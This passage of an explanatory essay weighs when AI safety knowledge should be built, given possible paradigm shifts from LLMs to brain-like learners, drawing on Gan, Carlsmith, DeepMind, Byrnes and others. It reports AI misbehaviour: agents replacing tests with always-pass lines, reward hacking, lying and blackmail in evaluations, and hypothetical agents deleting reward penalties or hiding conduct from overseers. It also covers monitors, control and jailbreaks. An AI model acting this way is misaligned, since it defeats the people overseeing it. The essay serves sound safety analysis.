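None of these figures is based on a measurement of how much safety research reduces danger. The main inputs are AI Futures Project's judgments, made for a worked example in a set of proposals it calls tentative. These inputs include the 18-month period, the 75 percent risk and the estimate that a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leaders stopped.

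The learning rate is an even less direct estimate. AI Futures Project judged that a system of outside safety assessments could reduce the risk from 75 to about 40 percent. Gan treated that system as a 12-month pause and calculated how productive safety research would need to be to achieve the same reduction. The resulting rate of 8.3 percent a month therefore combines two guesses about risk with an assumption about what the policy would do. Gan chose the 50 percent transfer of safety knowledge as an illustration, and no evidence supports it over, say, 20 or 90 percent.

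Other estimates of the danger are much lower. Gan cites a forecasting group that gave a 25 percent chance of takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of the risk were 5 to 10 percent. The model is more useful for comparing policies than for predicting the chance of a catastrophe.

### A sudden change of paradigm

Gan's formula spreads the loss smoothly over the capability scale. A new paradigm could make much of the knowledge useless at once, even if the new system were no more capable than the old one. Gan does not calculate this case, so the figures below use Gan's numbers to extend the model and are not results from the paper.

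Without any safety knowledge, running the final AI model in Gan's scenario would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month. Keeping the hazard to the cap of 0.0492 a month, or about a 5 percent chance of catastrophe each month, takes an *S* of about 4.05. The company might switch to a new kind of AI just after reaching this level. If the new AI is as capable as the old one and as dangerous without safety knowledge, but half of the company's safety knowledge doesn't apply to it, *S* drops to about 2.02 and the hazard rises 7.6-fold, to 0.37 a month. At that rate, the chance of catastrophe within a month would be 31 percent.

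Rebuilding the lost knowledge would take 8.6 months with all computing power on safety, or 23.5 months at the usual 5 percent share. Other losses give these results:

| Knowledge that survives the change | Rise in hazard | Time to rebuild, all computing power on safety | Time to rebuild, usual 5 percent share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | 1.5-fold | 1.7 months | 4.7 months |
| 75 percent | 2.8-fold | 4.3 months | 11.8 months |
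| 50 percent | 7.6-fold | 8.6 months | 23.5 months |
| 25 percent | 21-fold | 12.9 months | 35.3 months |
| None | 57-fold | 17.2 months | 47 months |

The change delays the safety date by the rebuilding time. This delay is much shorter than the many-year delays in the earlier example because AI already does much of the research in Gan's scenario. But capability also advances quickly there, and at full speed the whole period lasts only 18 months.

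If the company kept the new system running while it rebuilt its safety knowledge, and put all its computing power into safety, the hazard would gradually fall back to the cap, but the chance of catastrophe along the way would be about 75 percent. With the usual share going to safety, that chance would be about 98 percent. The company could avoid most of this danger if it could learn what it needed from small, weak versions of the new system.

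A sudden change also weakens the case for doing all the safety work first. In Gan's scenario, the company can delay for about a year before a rival catches up. If it still had that whole year when the paradigm changed, it could replace up to 70 percent of the knowledge it needs, but if it had already used the year to study the old kind of AI, it would have no time left. Studying the old paradigm later wouldn't help either, because the change makes recent knowledge as obsolete as early knowledge.

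The company could instead build up a surplus of safety knowledge, so that the half that remained after the change would be enough. It would need an *S* of 8.1 before the change, which would take another 17.2 months with all computing power on safety. That is twice as long as rebuilding afterwards, since half of the extra knowledge would be lost, but the company could do the work before the new system existed.

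All these figures assume that the new system is as dangerous as the old one before any safety work. If it were twice as dangerous, the company would need another 2.9 months of research with all its computing power, or 8 months at the usual share. If it were less than about an eighth as dangerous, the surviving half of the knowledge would be enough. Safety research might also be less productive on the new system. If each month of work gave half as much protection, every rebuilding time in the table would double. Byrnes expects brain-like AGI to be far harder to align, which could mean that it starts out more dangerous, that safety research on it is less productive, or both.

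### The safety range and the capability frontier

*Paths and waystations in AI safety* (Carlsmith, 2025) describes the same race without equations. A developer's *capability frontier* is the most powerful AI it has built or deployed so far. Its *safety range* extends up to the most powerful AI it could build or deploy safely. The aim is to keep the frontier inside the range. Safety progress extends the range, risk evaluation tracks both, and "capability restraint" holds development back when the frontier would otherwise leave the range.

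We can apply Gan's numbers here if we define the safety range as the highest capability at which running a model stays under the cap. In the sudden-loss example, the range shrinks from 1 to about 0.61 on the capability scale, which leaves the frontier far outside it even though the frontier hasn't moved. At full speed, the company would have passed 0.61 about two months before the end of the period.

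A single capability scale doesn't easily show a change in the *kind* of AI. Carlsmith acknowledges that capability has many dimensions and says the real aim is to avoid unsafe regions among them. He also counts knowing which paradigms are riskier as part of risk evaluation. A developer's safety range, like the safety date, would differ between kinds of AI, so switching paradigms could be dangerous even without a gain in overall capability.

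This is one reason to be wary of relying on a single pause. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith prefers rules that require developers to meet standards at each new stage of development before they continue. Under such rules, a developer would have to show that its methods worked on the new kind of system. If everyone regarded alignment as solved after one long pause, perhaps nobody would check whether the methods still worked.

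Gan's results also bear on the argument that delay is most valuable once AI can help with safety work. In *AI for AI safety*, Carlsmith uses "sweet spot" for the stage when AI can radically improve that work but cannot yet disempower humanity. In Gan's model, tripling the productivity of late research isn't enough to justify waiting unless early knowledge also fades. Carlsmith may have a much larger improvement in mind, which could change the result. Carlsmith also doubts that the total delay available to developers is fixed, because practice at slowing down early could make it easier to slow down again later.

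Both pictures imply that moving too fast is dangerous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, use Carlsmith's picture to argue that if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of AI before a stronger one replaces it. They therefore expect that faster development would mean less safety progress by the time AI reaches any given level of capability.

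*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) adds rivals' decisions to Gan's single-company model, again using largely assumed numbers. Three competing companies finish the period in 18 months, but would take 69 months under a common rule that served their joint interests. The rule lowers the risk of catastrophe from 75 to about 4 percent. But this version also assumes that all safety knowledge transfers. If a new paradigm appeared late in those 69 months, the companies could lose much of the protection they had gained by going slowly.

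Carlsmith's simple picture doesn't include rates at which knowledge accumulates or becomes obsolete, so it cannot show how long a recovery would take. Gan's can, but only by treating all safety knowledge as one quantity, *S*, so losing half of it has the same effect whether the company loses its methods for testing AI systems or its methods for training them to have good goals. In practice, the difference could be decisive, because a company that could still test the new system would at least find out that it was dangerous and could hold it back. A company left with only its training methods might keep using them without discovering that they no longer worked.

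## The view that today's kind of AI will reach the danger point

Many researchers expect that the first AI able to take control will be developed from the kinds of systems companies already build. If they are right, safety researchers can study similar systems now, and most of what they learn will still apply when that AI arrives.

### Prosaic alignment

In 2016, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued for working on this possibility. He used the term "prosaic AGI" for a system that would reproduce human behaviour using known learning algorithms and enough data and computing power, without any fundamentally new idea about how intelligence works. *Prosaic alignment* is the work of aligning such a system.

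Christiano did not expect prosaic AGI to be safe. He thought developers would most likely train it by reinforcement learning, and imagined an automated company rewarded during training for profit. It might beat human companies at making cheap widgets, but also at influencing governments, extortion and manipulation. Its shareholders would benefit only as long as they controlled its hardware and its reward signal. Reinforcement learning can optimise a score that a computer can easily calculate, but nobody knew how to use it to make a system pursue what people want.

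The argument for starting early was that alignment proposals depended little on the details still missing, such as the network's design. Studying the finished AGI might make researchers several times more efficient, but Christiano doubted that it would take them from having no idea how to proceed to having a solution.

Christiano also put a limit on how much researchers could gain by waiting. Suppose there are four equally likely designs for AGI, and each needs a completely different approach to alignment. A team that picks one today has a 25 percent chance of picking correctly, so knowing the design in advance would make its work at most four times as productive on average. In general, the limit is 1 divided by the probability of the most likely design. It applies even if no safety knowledge transfers between designs, but only if researchers can already describe the most likely one.

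Timing strengthened the case. Christiano guessed that an hour of alignment work matters about ten times as much if AI arrives within 15 years, because fewer people will have worked on the problem by then. An early arrival also makes prosaic AGI more likely, since there is less time for new ideas. Suppose, for illustration, that early and late arrival are equally likely, and that AGI would be prosaic in 50 percent of the early cases and 10 percent of the late ones. Prosaic AGI then has a 30 percent probability, but if early cases count ten times as much, it deserves about 46 percent of the weight. Forethought later questioned whether short timelines offer more leverage, and if they don't, that figure would be lower.

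Christiano claimed only a "reasonable chance", above 10 percent, of prosaic AGI. Some researchers, especially at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thought aligning it was probably infeasible without a much deeper understanding of intelligence. Christiano replied that it is very hard to show that a problem has no solution, and that strong evidence of infeasibility would be valuable because it would give countries and companies a reason to coordinate. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he was more optimistic than MIRI about aligning AI that resembles current systems.

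LLMs fit this forecast only partly. They came from scaling up known methods, but they learn to predict human text before they learn to pursue rewards. Much of the later optimism about alignment is based on that difference.

### Google DeepMind's planning assumptions

By 2025, Google DeepMind had based its safety planning on a version of Christiano's bet. The first assumption in its plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), is that the current paradigm, which the company defines broadly, will continue to dominate. The plan also assumes that AI need not stop at human level, that nobody knows when powerful AI will arrive but 2030 is plausible, that AI research done by AI might speed up progress, and that capabilities will grow fairly smoothly as developers put in more computing power and research effort.

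The first assumption would fail if progress within the current paradigm stalled or a new paradigm replaced it. Shah and colleagues argue against a stall. They attribute past progress to more computation, more data and better algorithms, and argue that these three trends can plausibly continue at recent rates until 2030 and should keep producing more capable AI.

Shah and colleagues argue against expecting a replacement for today's methods, because companies have already bought chips and built data centres for them and a large workforce has trained in them. While these methods keep improving, a company has little reason to risk money on an unproven alternative that might take many years. Shah and colleagues also know of no competing paradigm that shows similar promise. They acknowledge, however, that a cheaper paradigm becomes more attractive as frontier training becomes more expensive.

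They chose a five-year horizon because they could make informed estimates of computing power and data that far ahead, and because planning further ahead is hard in such a fast-moving field. As a cruder check, Filan suggested to Albanie that if the paradigm has lasted 12 years without a replacement, the chance of one might be roughly 1 in 12 a year, or about 35 percent over five years. That is a large risk for a fixed plan, but Albanie thought it highly likely that the company would revise the plan within that time.

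If progress stalled, much of the research would lose its relevance, but Shah and colleagues say their approach would "fail relatively gracefully" because the dangerous systems would not arrive either. If a new paradigm took over, many of their plans would no longer be appropriate and they would have to fundamentally rethink their approach.

But a stall in the current paradigm could lead to its replacement. Shah and colleagues argue that steady progress keeps money away from alternatives, which implies that a long stall would lead companies to look for them. The stall would then delay dangerous capability only until someone found an alternative, and safety methods built for the old paradigm might not work on the new one.

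The possibility of AGI by 2030 also affects which safety methods the company prefers. Shah and colleagues want an "anytime" approach, made up of methods that developers can quickly add to how they already train and run models. They recognise that slower, more theoretical work might give stronger and more general guarantees, but doubt it would be ready in time and leave it out of the plan.

Suppose, in the earlier example, that a general theory of alignment would take 15 years to develop and would then work on any kind of AI. If LLMs become dangerous first, after an average of 5 years, the theory has almost no chance of being ready. If a new paradigm becomes dangerous first, after an average of 15 years, the chance is 50 percent. If there is a 60 percent probability that LLMs become dangerous first, the theory would be ready in time in about 20 percent of cases. In nearly all of those cases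 the danger would come from a new paradigm, and methods built for LLMs might be useless. The value of an anytime method therefore depends on which paradigm becomes dangerous first as well as on when that happens.

Some of DeepMind's methods depend on how the system learns. In *amplified oversight*, AI helps people judge another AI's answers, with the goal of matching the judgement a person would give if they understood all the reasons for the answer and had unlimited time to think. Developers then use these judgements to train the model, and use monitors that need fewer resources to decide which of its later actions need the full check. Albanie told Filan that this work is closely tied to the core concepts of machine learning and relies on an implicit assumption about how developers will train the model. If the system learned very differently, DeepMind would have to reconsider how such judgements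 could change the system's behaviour at all. DeepMind's second line of defence, which limits what a misaligned model can access and monitors what it does, seems to depend less on training.

The smoothness assumption matters because smooth progress lets developers test their methods as they go. Shah and colleagues can tolerate surprises that are rare, moderate in size and limited to narrow abilities. A single step from chatbots to an AI that made all human work obsolete would almost certainly bring a major unforeseen problem.

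However, the assumption concerns progress relative to computing power and research effort, not calendar time. If AI does most of the research, several years' worth of effort might fit into weeks. Filan asked what would happen if the company had to prepare new safety measures every three days, and then every day and a half. Albanie replied that AI would have to do much of the safety work, and that development would have to stop if the company could not be confident enough in the next step. So even if the paradigm never changes, the plan depends on the company's willingness to pause when its checks fall behind development.

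### Why LLMs might be easy to align

DeepMind's assumptions give researchers a reason to work on today's kind of AI, but they do not imply that it is easy to align. A more optimistic group thinks that LLMs make both dangerous capability and safety arrive sooner, but bring safety forward by more.

Part of the case is that LLMs can talk and know a great deal about what people value long before they could take control of anything. One forum writer suggests that developers could even ask a model during training whether it is developing bad drives, before those drives become firmly established. The same writer counts dependence on computing power as an advantage, since it limits the number of competitors and slows them down. A commenter objected that neural networks are unusually opaque, and that an AI made of hand-written rules would be much easier to analyse.

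Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* recounts that leading AI researchers were still debating in 2019 whether AI could ever understand human values. A prominent system at the time, AlphaGo Zero, had mastered Go by playing millions of games against itself, and it was unclear how anyone would teach such a system ethics. Pre-training on human text has since given LLMs a working understanding of words like "helpful" and "harmful", and Anthropic's written constitution for its Claude models relies on this understanding.

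Adrià Garriga-Alonso, formerly of the safety organisations FAR.AI and Redwood Research, became so optimistic about alignment that he quit his job in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. In *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, he argues that companies have applied more and more RL, yet their models have only become better at doing what developers intend.

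One piece of evidence comes from a test in which a trading agent built on ChatGPT made an illegal trade on inside information while its managers pressed it for results. Garriga-Alonso thinks the model inferred that the managers wanted the trade. The rate of such behaviour fell to nearly 0 percent when the instructions strongly discouraged it and rose to nearly 100 percent when they strongly encouraged it. This supports the claim that the model was trying to please people rather than pursuing a goal of its own. It also means that the model's good behaviour depended on someone thinking to forbid insider trading.

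In another experiment, Cundy and Gleave trained a simple detector to recognise lying from a model's internal activity, then used it in reinforcement learning to reward honesty. The rate of lies fell from 25 to 5 percent. Garriga-Alonso notes that the detector kept working throughout, even though the researchers never updated it and the model could have learned to fool it instead of lying less.

*Reward hacking* means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. Garriga-Alonso had expected RL to produce much more of it, but he saw less with each new release. Models would also admit to it when asked. Results were less encouraging for *jailbreaks*, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules. Research at FAR.AI found that larger models were not consistently better at resisting jailbreaks unless developers trained them to be.

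David Dalrymple, who directs a programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency and writes as davidad, changed his estimate even more. According to Transformer, in January 2026 he lowered his probability that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent, even assuming no further progress on alignment.

In *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions*, a discussion with Vals, David Dalrymple (davidad) describes good values as a "basin", meaning that an AI that starts inside it will tend to improve its values as it reflects and trains further. Getting a randomly initialised network into the basin by RL alone would be almost impossibly hard, because the designers would have to put an enormous amount of information about human values into the reward. Pre-training supplies that information from human writing. Dalrymple considers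 it crucial that today's models absorb human literature *before* they begin to pursue goals. He still thinks that training an AI from scratch to win, as with AlphaZero, could produce an amoral optimiser.

In *Dialogue*, a second conversation, Davidad argues that learning nearly all human concepts has turned out to be the most efficient way to gain strategic ability. If so, competition would push companies towards AI that is easier to align. Gabriel Alfour, the other participant, sees no sign that LLMs have found a coherent idea of goodness, since their moral answers vary so much with the prompt. Davidad concedes that LLMs still often try to deceive users. He also acknowledges that his renewed confidence came partly from talking to LLMs, and accepts that this should make some readers suspicious.

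Dalrymple's lower figure also doesn't mean people are much less likely to lose control. He thinks it would be a mistake for recognisable humans to keep control of the distant future and expects well-meaning AI to do better. Someone who wants people to stay in charge could accept all his predictions about AI behaviour and still consider the outcome a failure.

Finally, optimists argue that developers can learn from mistakes. Garriga-Alonso argues that no single new model will gain a decisive advantage, because training is expensive, models improve fairly slowly during training, and progress so far has been very smooth. Each aligned model can then help to supervise the next. Researchers can also deliberately build models with a known form of misalignment, called "model organisms", and test whether their methods can remove it.

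This optimism depends on a narrower definition of the current paradigm than DeepMind's. Shah and colleagues count both LLMs and the RL system that mastered Go as examples of the current paradigm, while Dalrymple treats that line of game-playing systems as the example of what could go wrong. Evidence that AI will keep using learning and search is therefore not evidence that it will keep starting from human text.

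### Whether good behaviour will last

Many critics of this optimism agree that current models behave fairly well. Evan Hubinger, who leads work on stress-testing alignment at Anthropic, considers most of them "pretty well aligned" in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025). According to *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), more capable models are better aligned on several measures, but their alignment has not improved enough to match the higher stakes. If a model does ten times as much consequential work and makes bad choices half as often, it still makes five times as many bad choices.

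It is less clear what good behaviour proves. As *An Explication of Alignment Optimism* (2026) points out, people trust current models largely because the models couldn't seize power even if they tried. An AI with dangerous goals might have no reason to act on them yet, so it could behave exactly like one with good goals. Garriga-Alonso answers that such a model would also be too weak to hide its plans, and that its chain of thought would reveal them. Researchers had read many chains of thought and, he says, had never seen a model scheming to take over the world.

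How reassuring this is depends on how often bad goals would show up in the text. Suppose a model has a 30 percent chance of having dangerous goals before any checks. If the checks would reveal such goals 80 percent of the time and never raise a false alarm, a clean result lowers the chance to about 8 percent. If they would reveal them only 10 percent of the time, the chance falls only to about 28 percent. Most of the reassurance could therefore disappear, without any visible change in behaviour, if models hid their goals better or had a design that let them reason outside readable text. One forum commenter who expects such designs raised this objection with Garriga-Alonso. He thought it was a good one but replied that the internal workings of some of these networks might be easier to study.

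Heavier RL is another reason for doubt, because an AI that practises long tasks for reward might learn that deception and extra resources help it succeed. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, lists early signs of trouble among the first models trained with a large amount of RL: Claude Sonnet 3.7 often cheated on programming tests, OpenAI's o1 showed high rates of deception in evaluations, and o3 lied a lot. In other research designed to provoke misbehaviour, models have resorted to blackmail.

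These findings count against the idea that alignment happens by default, but they don't show that more RL must make models worse. Leike thinks the problem increasingly looks solvable. If models cheated after the first large increase in RL but later models cheated less, developers may have learned to correct the problem, as the optimists hoped. That success depends on continued work, though. Garriga-Alonso himself wrote to an Anthropic researcher that everyone would be in terrible shape if the whole field quit.

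Success on these models also does not show what will happen when people can no longer judge the work. Leike told Transformer that alignment was still "on easy mode" because models were not really superhuman yet. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research said that basic methods for using AI to oversee AI had worked better than expected, but that much would start to break down with models far beyond human ability. AI already exceeds human ability in parts of mathematics, where a computer can check the proof, but no such checker exists for most of the decisions that people might hand over to AI.

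### Two early dates and little reset

If today's kind of AI reaches the danger point, dangerous capability probably arrives early, and safety can too, because researchers are already working on the right kind of system. Uncertainty about the paradigm no longer links the two dates, though computing power and other shared factors still do. Safety knowledge may lose some value as models change, but it does not suddenly become obsolete.

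Even if safety methods arrive early, dangerous capability may arrive first. In the worked example, where the methods take 7 years on average, safety had only a 34 percent chance of coming first if LLMs were the dangerous system. If LLMs are easier to align and the methods take 4 years on average, the chance rises to 58 percent. At 2 years, it would be 73 percent. Optimists and pessimists who agree about the paradigm can therefore disagree about the outcome because they expect different safety dates.

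One forum writer has become more optimistic because of the properties of LLMs, but guesses that alignment is only 10 to 20 percent finished and very likely won't be ready in time. The writer estimates that people have spent 3,600 to 27,000 person-years on AI safety, compared with 15,000 to 30,000 on making steam engines safe and more than 3 million on the rocketry that led to the Moon landings. These estimates came largely from chatbots, and nobody knows which comparison is closest, but they illustrate how a problem could be solvable with existing methods and still need far more work than people have done.

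The DeepMind plan also focuses on AI that matches the top 1 percent of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks, and leaves the new risks of superintelligence for later. If a system at that level could already take control, the plan addresses the right safety date. If only a much more capable successor could, some of the plan's methods might stop working before it arrived, even without a change of paradigm.

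On this view, safety work makes a large difference because little of it is wasted. Greenblatt estimates that the existential risk from misalignment could fall to 7 percent if governments coordinated internationally and the world invested heavily in safety. The AI researcher Stuart Russell thinks safe AI is possible but that companies won't build it without regulation, since they would have to make their systems millions of times safer to meet the standards people expect of nuclear reactors. For anyone confident that LLMs will reach the danger point first, the urgent task is to do safety work on existing models, and to slow AI development if that work falls behind.

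## The view that a different kind of learning system will reach it, and safety work must largely start again

Steven Byrnes thinks most safety work on existing models would be of little use against the AI that worries him most. In his two *Foom & Doom* essays (2025), he argues that LLMs will not reach *superintelligence*, an AI that works things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. He expects someone to discover a brain-like learning system that reaches superintelligence suddenly and with little computing power, and lacks the features that make today's chatbots fairly easy to align.

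This is a minority view. Byrnes estimates that more than 95 percent of people in AI safety and governance see LLMs as on a smooth path to superintelligence. Doubt that LLMs will be enough is more common. According to Transformer, LeCun said before leaving Meta that scaling up LLMs would not be enough to reach human-level AI, and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever thinks the field is back in an "age of research". Byrnes also expects whatever replaces LLMs to be much more dangerous.

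### Why LLMs might stop short

Byrnes has never published a full case that LLMs cannot become superintelligent. He believes people can figure things out over long periods in a way that LLMs never will. His example in 2025 was founding a company and building it to a billion dollars a year in revenue without human help. A commenter objected that hardly any human could do that either. Byrnes replied that he meant it as an example of a task far beyond current AI, not as a definition of AGI.

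In *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* (2026), he does defend the narrower claim that the abilities of LLMs come mainly from copying human text. Pre-training turns an observation directly into a behaviour. If the next word in a document is "coat", the model becomes more likely to write "coat" in that context. People don't work like this, and someone who overhears a strange remark may just say "huh?" instead of repeating it.

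Byrnes illustrates the point with admittedly made-up figures for a difficult mathematical proof. An untrained network might have a 10⁻⁵⁰ chance of writing a correct proof. Pre-training raises that to 0.1 percent, training on human preferences to 1 percent, and RL with automatic checks to 30 percent. Pre-training multiplies the chance by 10⁴⁷, and the later training multiplies it by 300. On a logarithmic scale, pre-training accounts for about 95 percent of the improvement.

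A training stage can account for a large share of a model's improvement without accounting for a large share of what matters for safety. One commenter pointed out that pre-training teaches a model many facts, such as which pastry a particular bakery is known for, while RL may change its goals and general way of reasoning. Byrnes broadly agreed, but added that pre-training also shapes behaviour that looks like pursuing a goal. For example, a model trained only to predict text may continue "I'm cold" with a plan to put on a coat.

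Recent results in mathematics make it harder to be confident about any limit on LLMs. In 2025, Byrnes cited the Riemann hypothesis as a problem that remained unsolved despite a million-dollar prize, and AI helped to prove it in November 2026. Byrnes had argued in July that mathematicians could quickly understand the AI results of the time using concepts they already had, whereas AlphaZero, in training runs of up to 72 hours, went far beyond what humans had learned about chess and Go over centuries. That distinction may still hold, but there are now fewer things that LLMs supposedly cannot do.

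Byrnes is confident that LLMs will never invent technology centuries ahead of ours and colonise the galaxy. But he only leans towards thinking that they could not wipe out humanity, leaving aside whether the LLMs could survive afterwards. The capability date depends on this weaker judgement, since an AI could take control long before it could colonise a galaxy. Byrnes therefore wants much more work on the risks from LLMs, even though he thinks brain-like AGI is the more likely danger.

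### A sudden arrival on a small computer

Byrnes's main evidence that a better algorithm exists is the human brain. He argues that the brain's basic learning method cannot be extremely complicated, because the human genome has only about 25,000 genes, which must also describe the rest of the body. Yet people invented farming, science and rockets using the same brain design, without modification.

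He guesses that a brain-like AGI could learn from scratch on something like a single gaming graphics chip, with about a thousandth of the computation that went into training LLMs in 2022. He thinks that once such a system did anything impressive that LLMs could not, superintelligence would be at most about 30 person-years of research away. In calendar time, going from apparent irrelevance to superintelligence might take two years at most, or happen within a single training run.

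This would rule out the step-by-step testing that Google DeepMind's plan and many optimists rely on. If a system went from toy problems to superintelligence in one training run, researchers would have no intermediate generations to learn from. Limits on large computing clusters would not help much, because by Byrnes's estimate tens of thousands of groups could afford to train such a system.

He also doubts that the new systems could help with alignment in time. He expects that by the time one of them could do useful alignment research, inventing superintelligence would be easier for it. He thinks LLMs will remain research tools, comparable to programming libraries or search engines, a view that was more plausible in mid-2025 than at the end of 2026.

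The figures for hardware and research time are among the least supported parts of the argument. They come largely from Byrnes's opinions about what the brain computes, and he does not defend them in detail in the essays. But the alignment problems he describes don't depend on these figures. A brain-like system that needed a huge data centre and ten years of development could have all the same problems, though people would have more time to notice and work on them.

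### Goals that come from code

Byrnes expects brain-like AGI to choose its actions through RL and planning. In this respect it would be closer to MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned to play board games and video games, than to an LLM. Asterisk's *The sweet lesson of neuroscience* describes the view of the brain behind this comparison. One part of the brain starts out much like an untrained neural network and learns from experience. Another part is mostly hardwired and supplies the goals and rewards that shape this learning. In an artificial version, programmers would have to provide the second part.

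The usual ways of making an LLM helpful start from behaviour it has learned by imitating human text. A pre-trained LLM can produce kind, rude, honest and dishonest text. Training on human preferences makes some of these patterns more likely, and usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the pre-trained model. A written constitution or a prompt also selects among behaviours the model has already learned. According to *Foom & Doom 2*, a brain-like system would have no such human behaviour to select from. Watching someone queue for ice cream would teach it that queuing leads to ice cream, but would not make it want to queue or care whether anyone else got served.

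Monitoring the chain of thought would probably fail for a similar reason. An LLM writes readable reasoning because it learned from readable human text. In Byrnes's account, RL usually rewards the final result, so nothing in the reward keeps the reasoning legible. A few commenters thought readable text could already hide much of what an LLM was doing. A system that never learned to reason in human language might produce no text for monitors to read.

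The new system's goals would come instead from its *reward function*, the code that calculates its score. Suppose a company puts an RL agent in charge of its help desk, where 100 complaints arrive each day. The programmer wants the agent to solve customers' problems and writes a reward function that deducts one point for every complaint still open at midnight.

| What the agent does | Problems solved | Complaints open at midnight | Daily reward |
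|---|---|---|---|
| Works through the complaints properly | 90 | 10 | −10 |
| Closes every complaint without reading it | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Removes the complaint form from the website | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both kinds of cheating score better than good work. Even if the programmer blocks the agent from closing unread complaints, removing the form still scores 10 points a day more than solving 90 problems. A clever agent might understand what the programmer wanted, but the code gives it no points for doing that. An LLM asked in plain English to keep complaints down would probably try to solve the problems behind them, because that is what people usually mean.

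Real agents have found similar loopholes. *Foom & Doom 2* mentions an agent that paused a game of Tetris forever to avoid losing. It also describes a reward for writing code that passes tests, which an agent can earn by replacing the tests with a line that always reports success. In *RL & search is a terrifying way to build AGI* (2026), Byrnes recounts how an evolutionary algorithm produced a player for tic-tac-toe on an infinite board. The player won by requesting moves so far away that its opponent's program crashed.

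These cases did no harm, because the programmers could see the problem and fix it. Finding and fixing bad behaviour is a common safety method for LLMs too. Byrnes thinks it works only while people can respond to whatever the agent does. An agent that could plan in the real world might predict that the programmer would object, and hide its behaviour until the programmer could no longer stop it.

A more flexible option is to train a second network on human judgements and use its score as the reward. Developers already do this with LLMs. An LLM pushed too hard towards a high score may produce nonsense, such as repeating the word "bean", and developers avoid this by limiting how far it drifts from the pre-trained model. Byrnes expects a powerful planner to find something more dangerous than nonsense, such as a way to trick the scoring network. Penalising unfamiliar behaviour would make this harder,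 but it would also discourage the original ideas people want from the system, so he expects developers to weaken the penalty.

Such a judge can also punish only the bad behaviour it detects. According to Byrnes, training would then not distinguish an agent that avoids doing bad things from one that avoids getting caught. Silver and Sutton's proposed experiential agents, whose rewards would adapt to users' feedback, might have the same problem. Byrnes considers alignment unsolved for both their design and LeCun's.

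### Goals the reward cannot correct in time

Even a well-designed reward may not produce the intended goal. An RL agent usually has to decide whether a new plan is worth trying before it receives the actual reward, so it uses a *value function*, an estimate of future reward learned from past experience. *Goal misgeneralisation* occurs when an agent's learned goals lead it to do the wrong thing in a new situation.

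Suppose the help-desk programmer adds a penalty of 1,000 points for removing the complaint form, but the agent has no access to the website during training. The penalty never applies then, so the value function does not reflect it. If the agent later gains access and removes the form, it ordinarily loses 1,000 points and learns not to do it again.

A more capable agent might read its own code, notice the penalty and delete it before removing the form, so it would never receive the correction. Byrnes writes more generally that an agent may remove a part of the reward that has not yet influenced what it wants. Developers use further training to correct LLMs, but here it would come too late.

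Byrnes doesn't think every unfamiliar situation poses this danger, because an agent that keeps learning gets corrected soon after most mistakes. *Foom & Doom 2* limits the danger to irreversible actions, such as rewriting the reward or building another AGI, and to experiences the agent deliberately avoids, as a person might refuse an addictive drug. Continual learning therefore makes some alignment failures easier to correct but creates other problems.

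### Testing and supervising a system that keeps learning

Before releasing an LLM, developers can test nearly the same model people will use, because its weights mostly stay fixed. A brain-like system would change its weights as it worked. It might fail a test of hacking ability in March and teach itself to hack by June. It might also discover new options and new ways of understanding the world, which Byrnes argues could change its goals. A safety test would then apply only to the system as it was on the day it was tested.

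Developers could freeze the weights and test each version before using it. That might restore some of the value of testing, but it would remove one of the system's main advantages, the ability to learn on the job.

Continual learning would also weaken amplified oversight, the use of AI to help people judge another AI's work. In one version, trusted but weaker AI systems check a small sample of a stronger system's decisions. *Foom & Doom 2* gives the example of an AI that has spent six months planning a new company. Each of its decisions depends on what it has learned along the way, so a supervisor cannot judge one in isolation.

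Suppose, using invented numbers, that the AI makes 1,000 decisions and each takes an hour to check. Checking one at random takes one hour if the decisions are independent, but about 500 hours on average if the supervisor has to understand all the earlier ones first. Good records could reduce the longer time a lot, so the strength of the objection depends on how much of its knowledge the AI can explain.

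The supervisor also has to be trustworthy. Byrnes does not know how to build even a weak brain-like AI that people could trust. He regards LLMs as mostly trustworthy, but in 2025 he considered them too weak to make a large difference. More capable LLMs could help, but they would not necessarily understand an unfamiliar learner well enough to judge it. A supervisor that kept learning might also change as it tried to understand the stronger system, giving people less reason to trust it.

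Ryan Greenblatt disagrees with much of this. He thinks that interpretability, training on human feedback and methods for controlling untrusted AI could carry over fairly directly to systems like MuZero. Byrnes accepts that control has worked for RL agents so far, but he thinks this is mainly because they were confined to games and other narrow settings.

### Whether LLMs are evidence about AGI at all

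Byrnes argues that particular safety methods would fail on a different kind of AI. In *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment*, Thane Ruthenis makes the stronger claim that studying today's AI can teach us very little about aligning AGI.

Ruthenis starts by observing that humans can model the world, make hidden plans, deceive each other and fight over small differences in values. The traditional worry about AGI is about artificial systems that can do these things better. Ruthenis agrees with optimists that LLMs contain no hidden planner of this kind, but concludes that LLMs are not the systems people were worried about. In his view, the limits that make LLMs safe also prevent them from becoming AGI.

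The inference depends on the premise that LLMs lack the kind of planning that makes AGI dangerous. If they have even a weak form of it, their behaviour is relevant evidence. Someone unsure about the premise should give that evidence some weight.

Suppose you think aligning AGI is equally likely to be easy or hard. If LLMs share the important kind of planning, you would expect an 80 percent chance that they behave well if alignment is easy, and a 20 percent chance if it is hard. If they don't share it, the chance is 50 percent either way. You then observe that they behave well.

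| Chance that LLMs share the important kind of planning | Probability that alignment is easy, after observing good behaviour |
|---|---|
| 100 percent | 80 percent |
| 30 percent | 59 percent |
| 5 percent | 51.5 percent |

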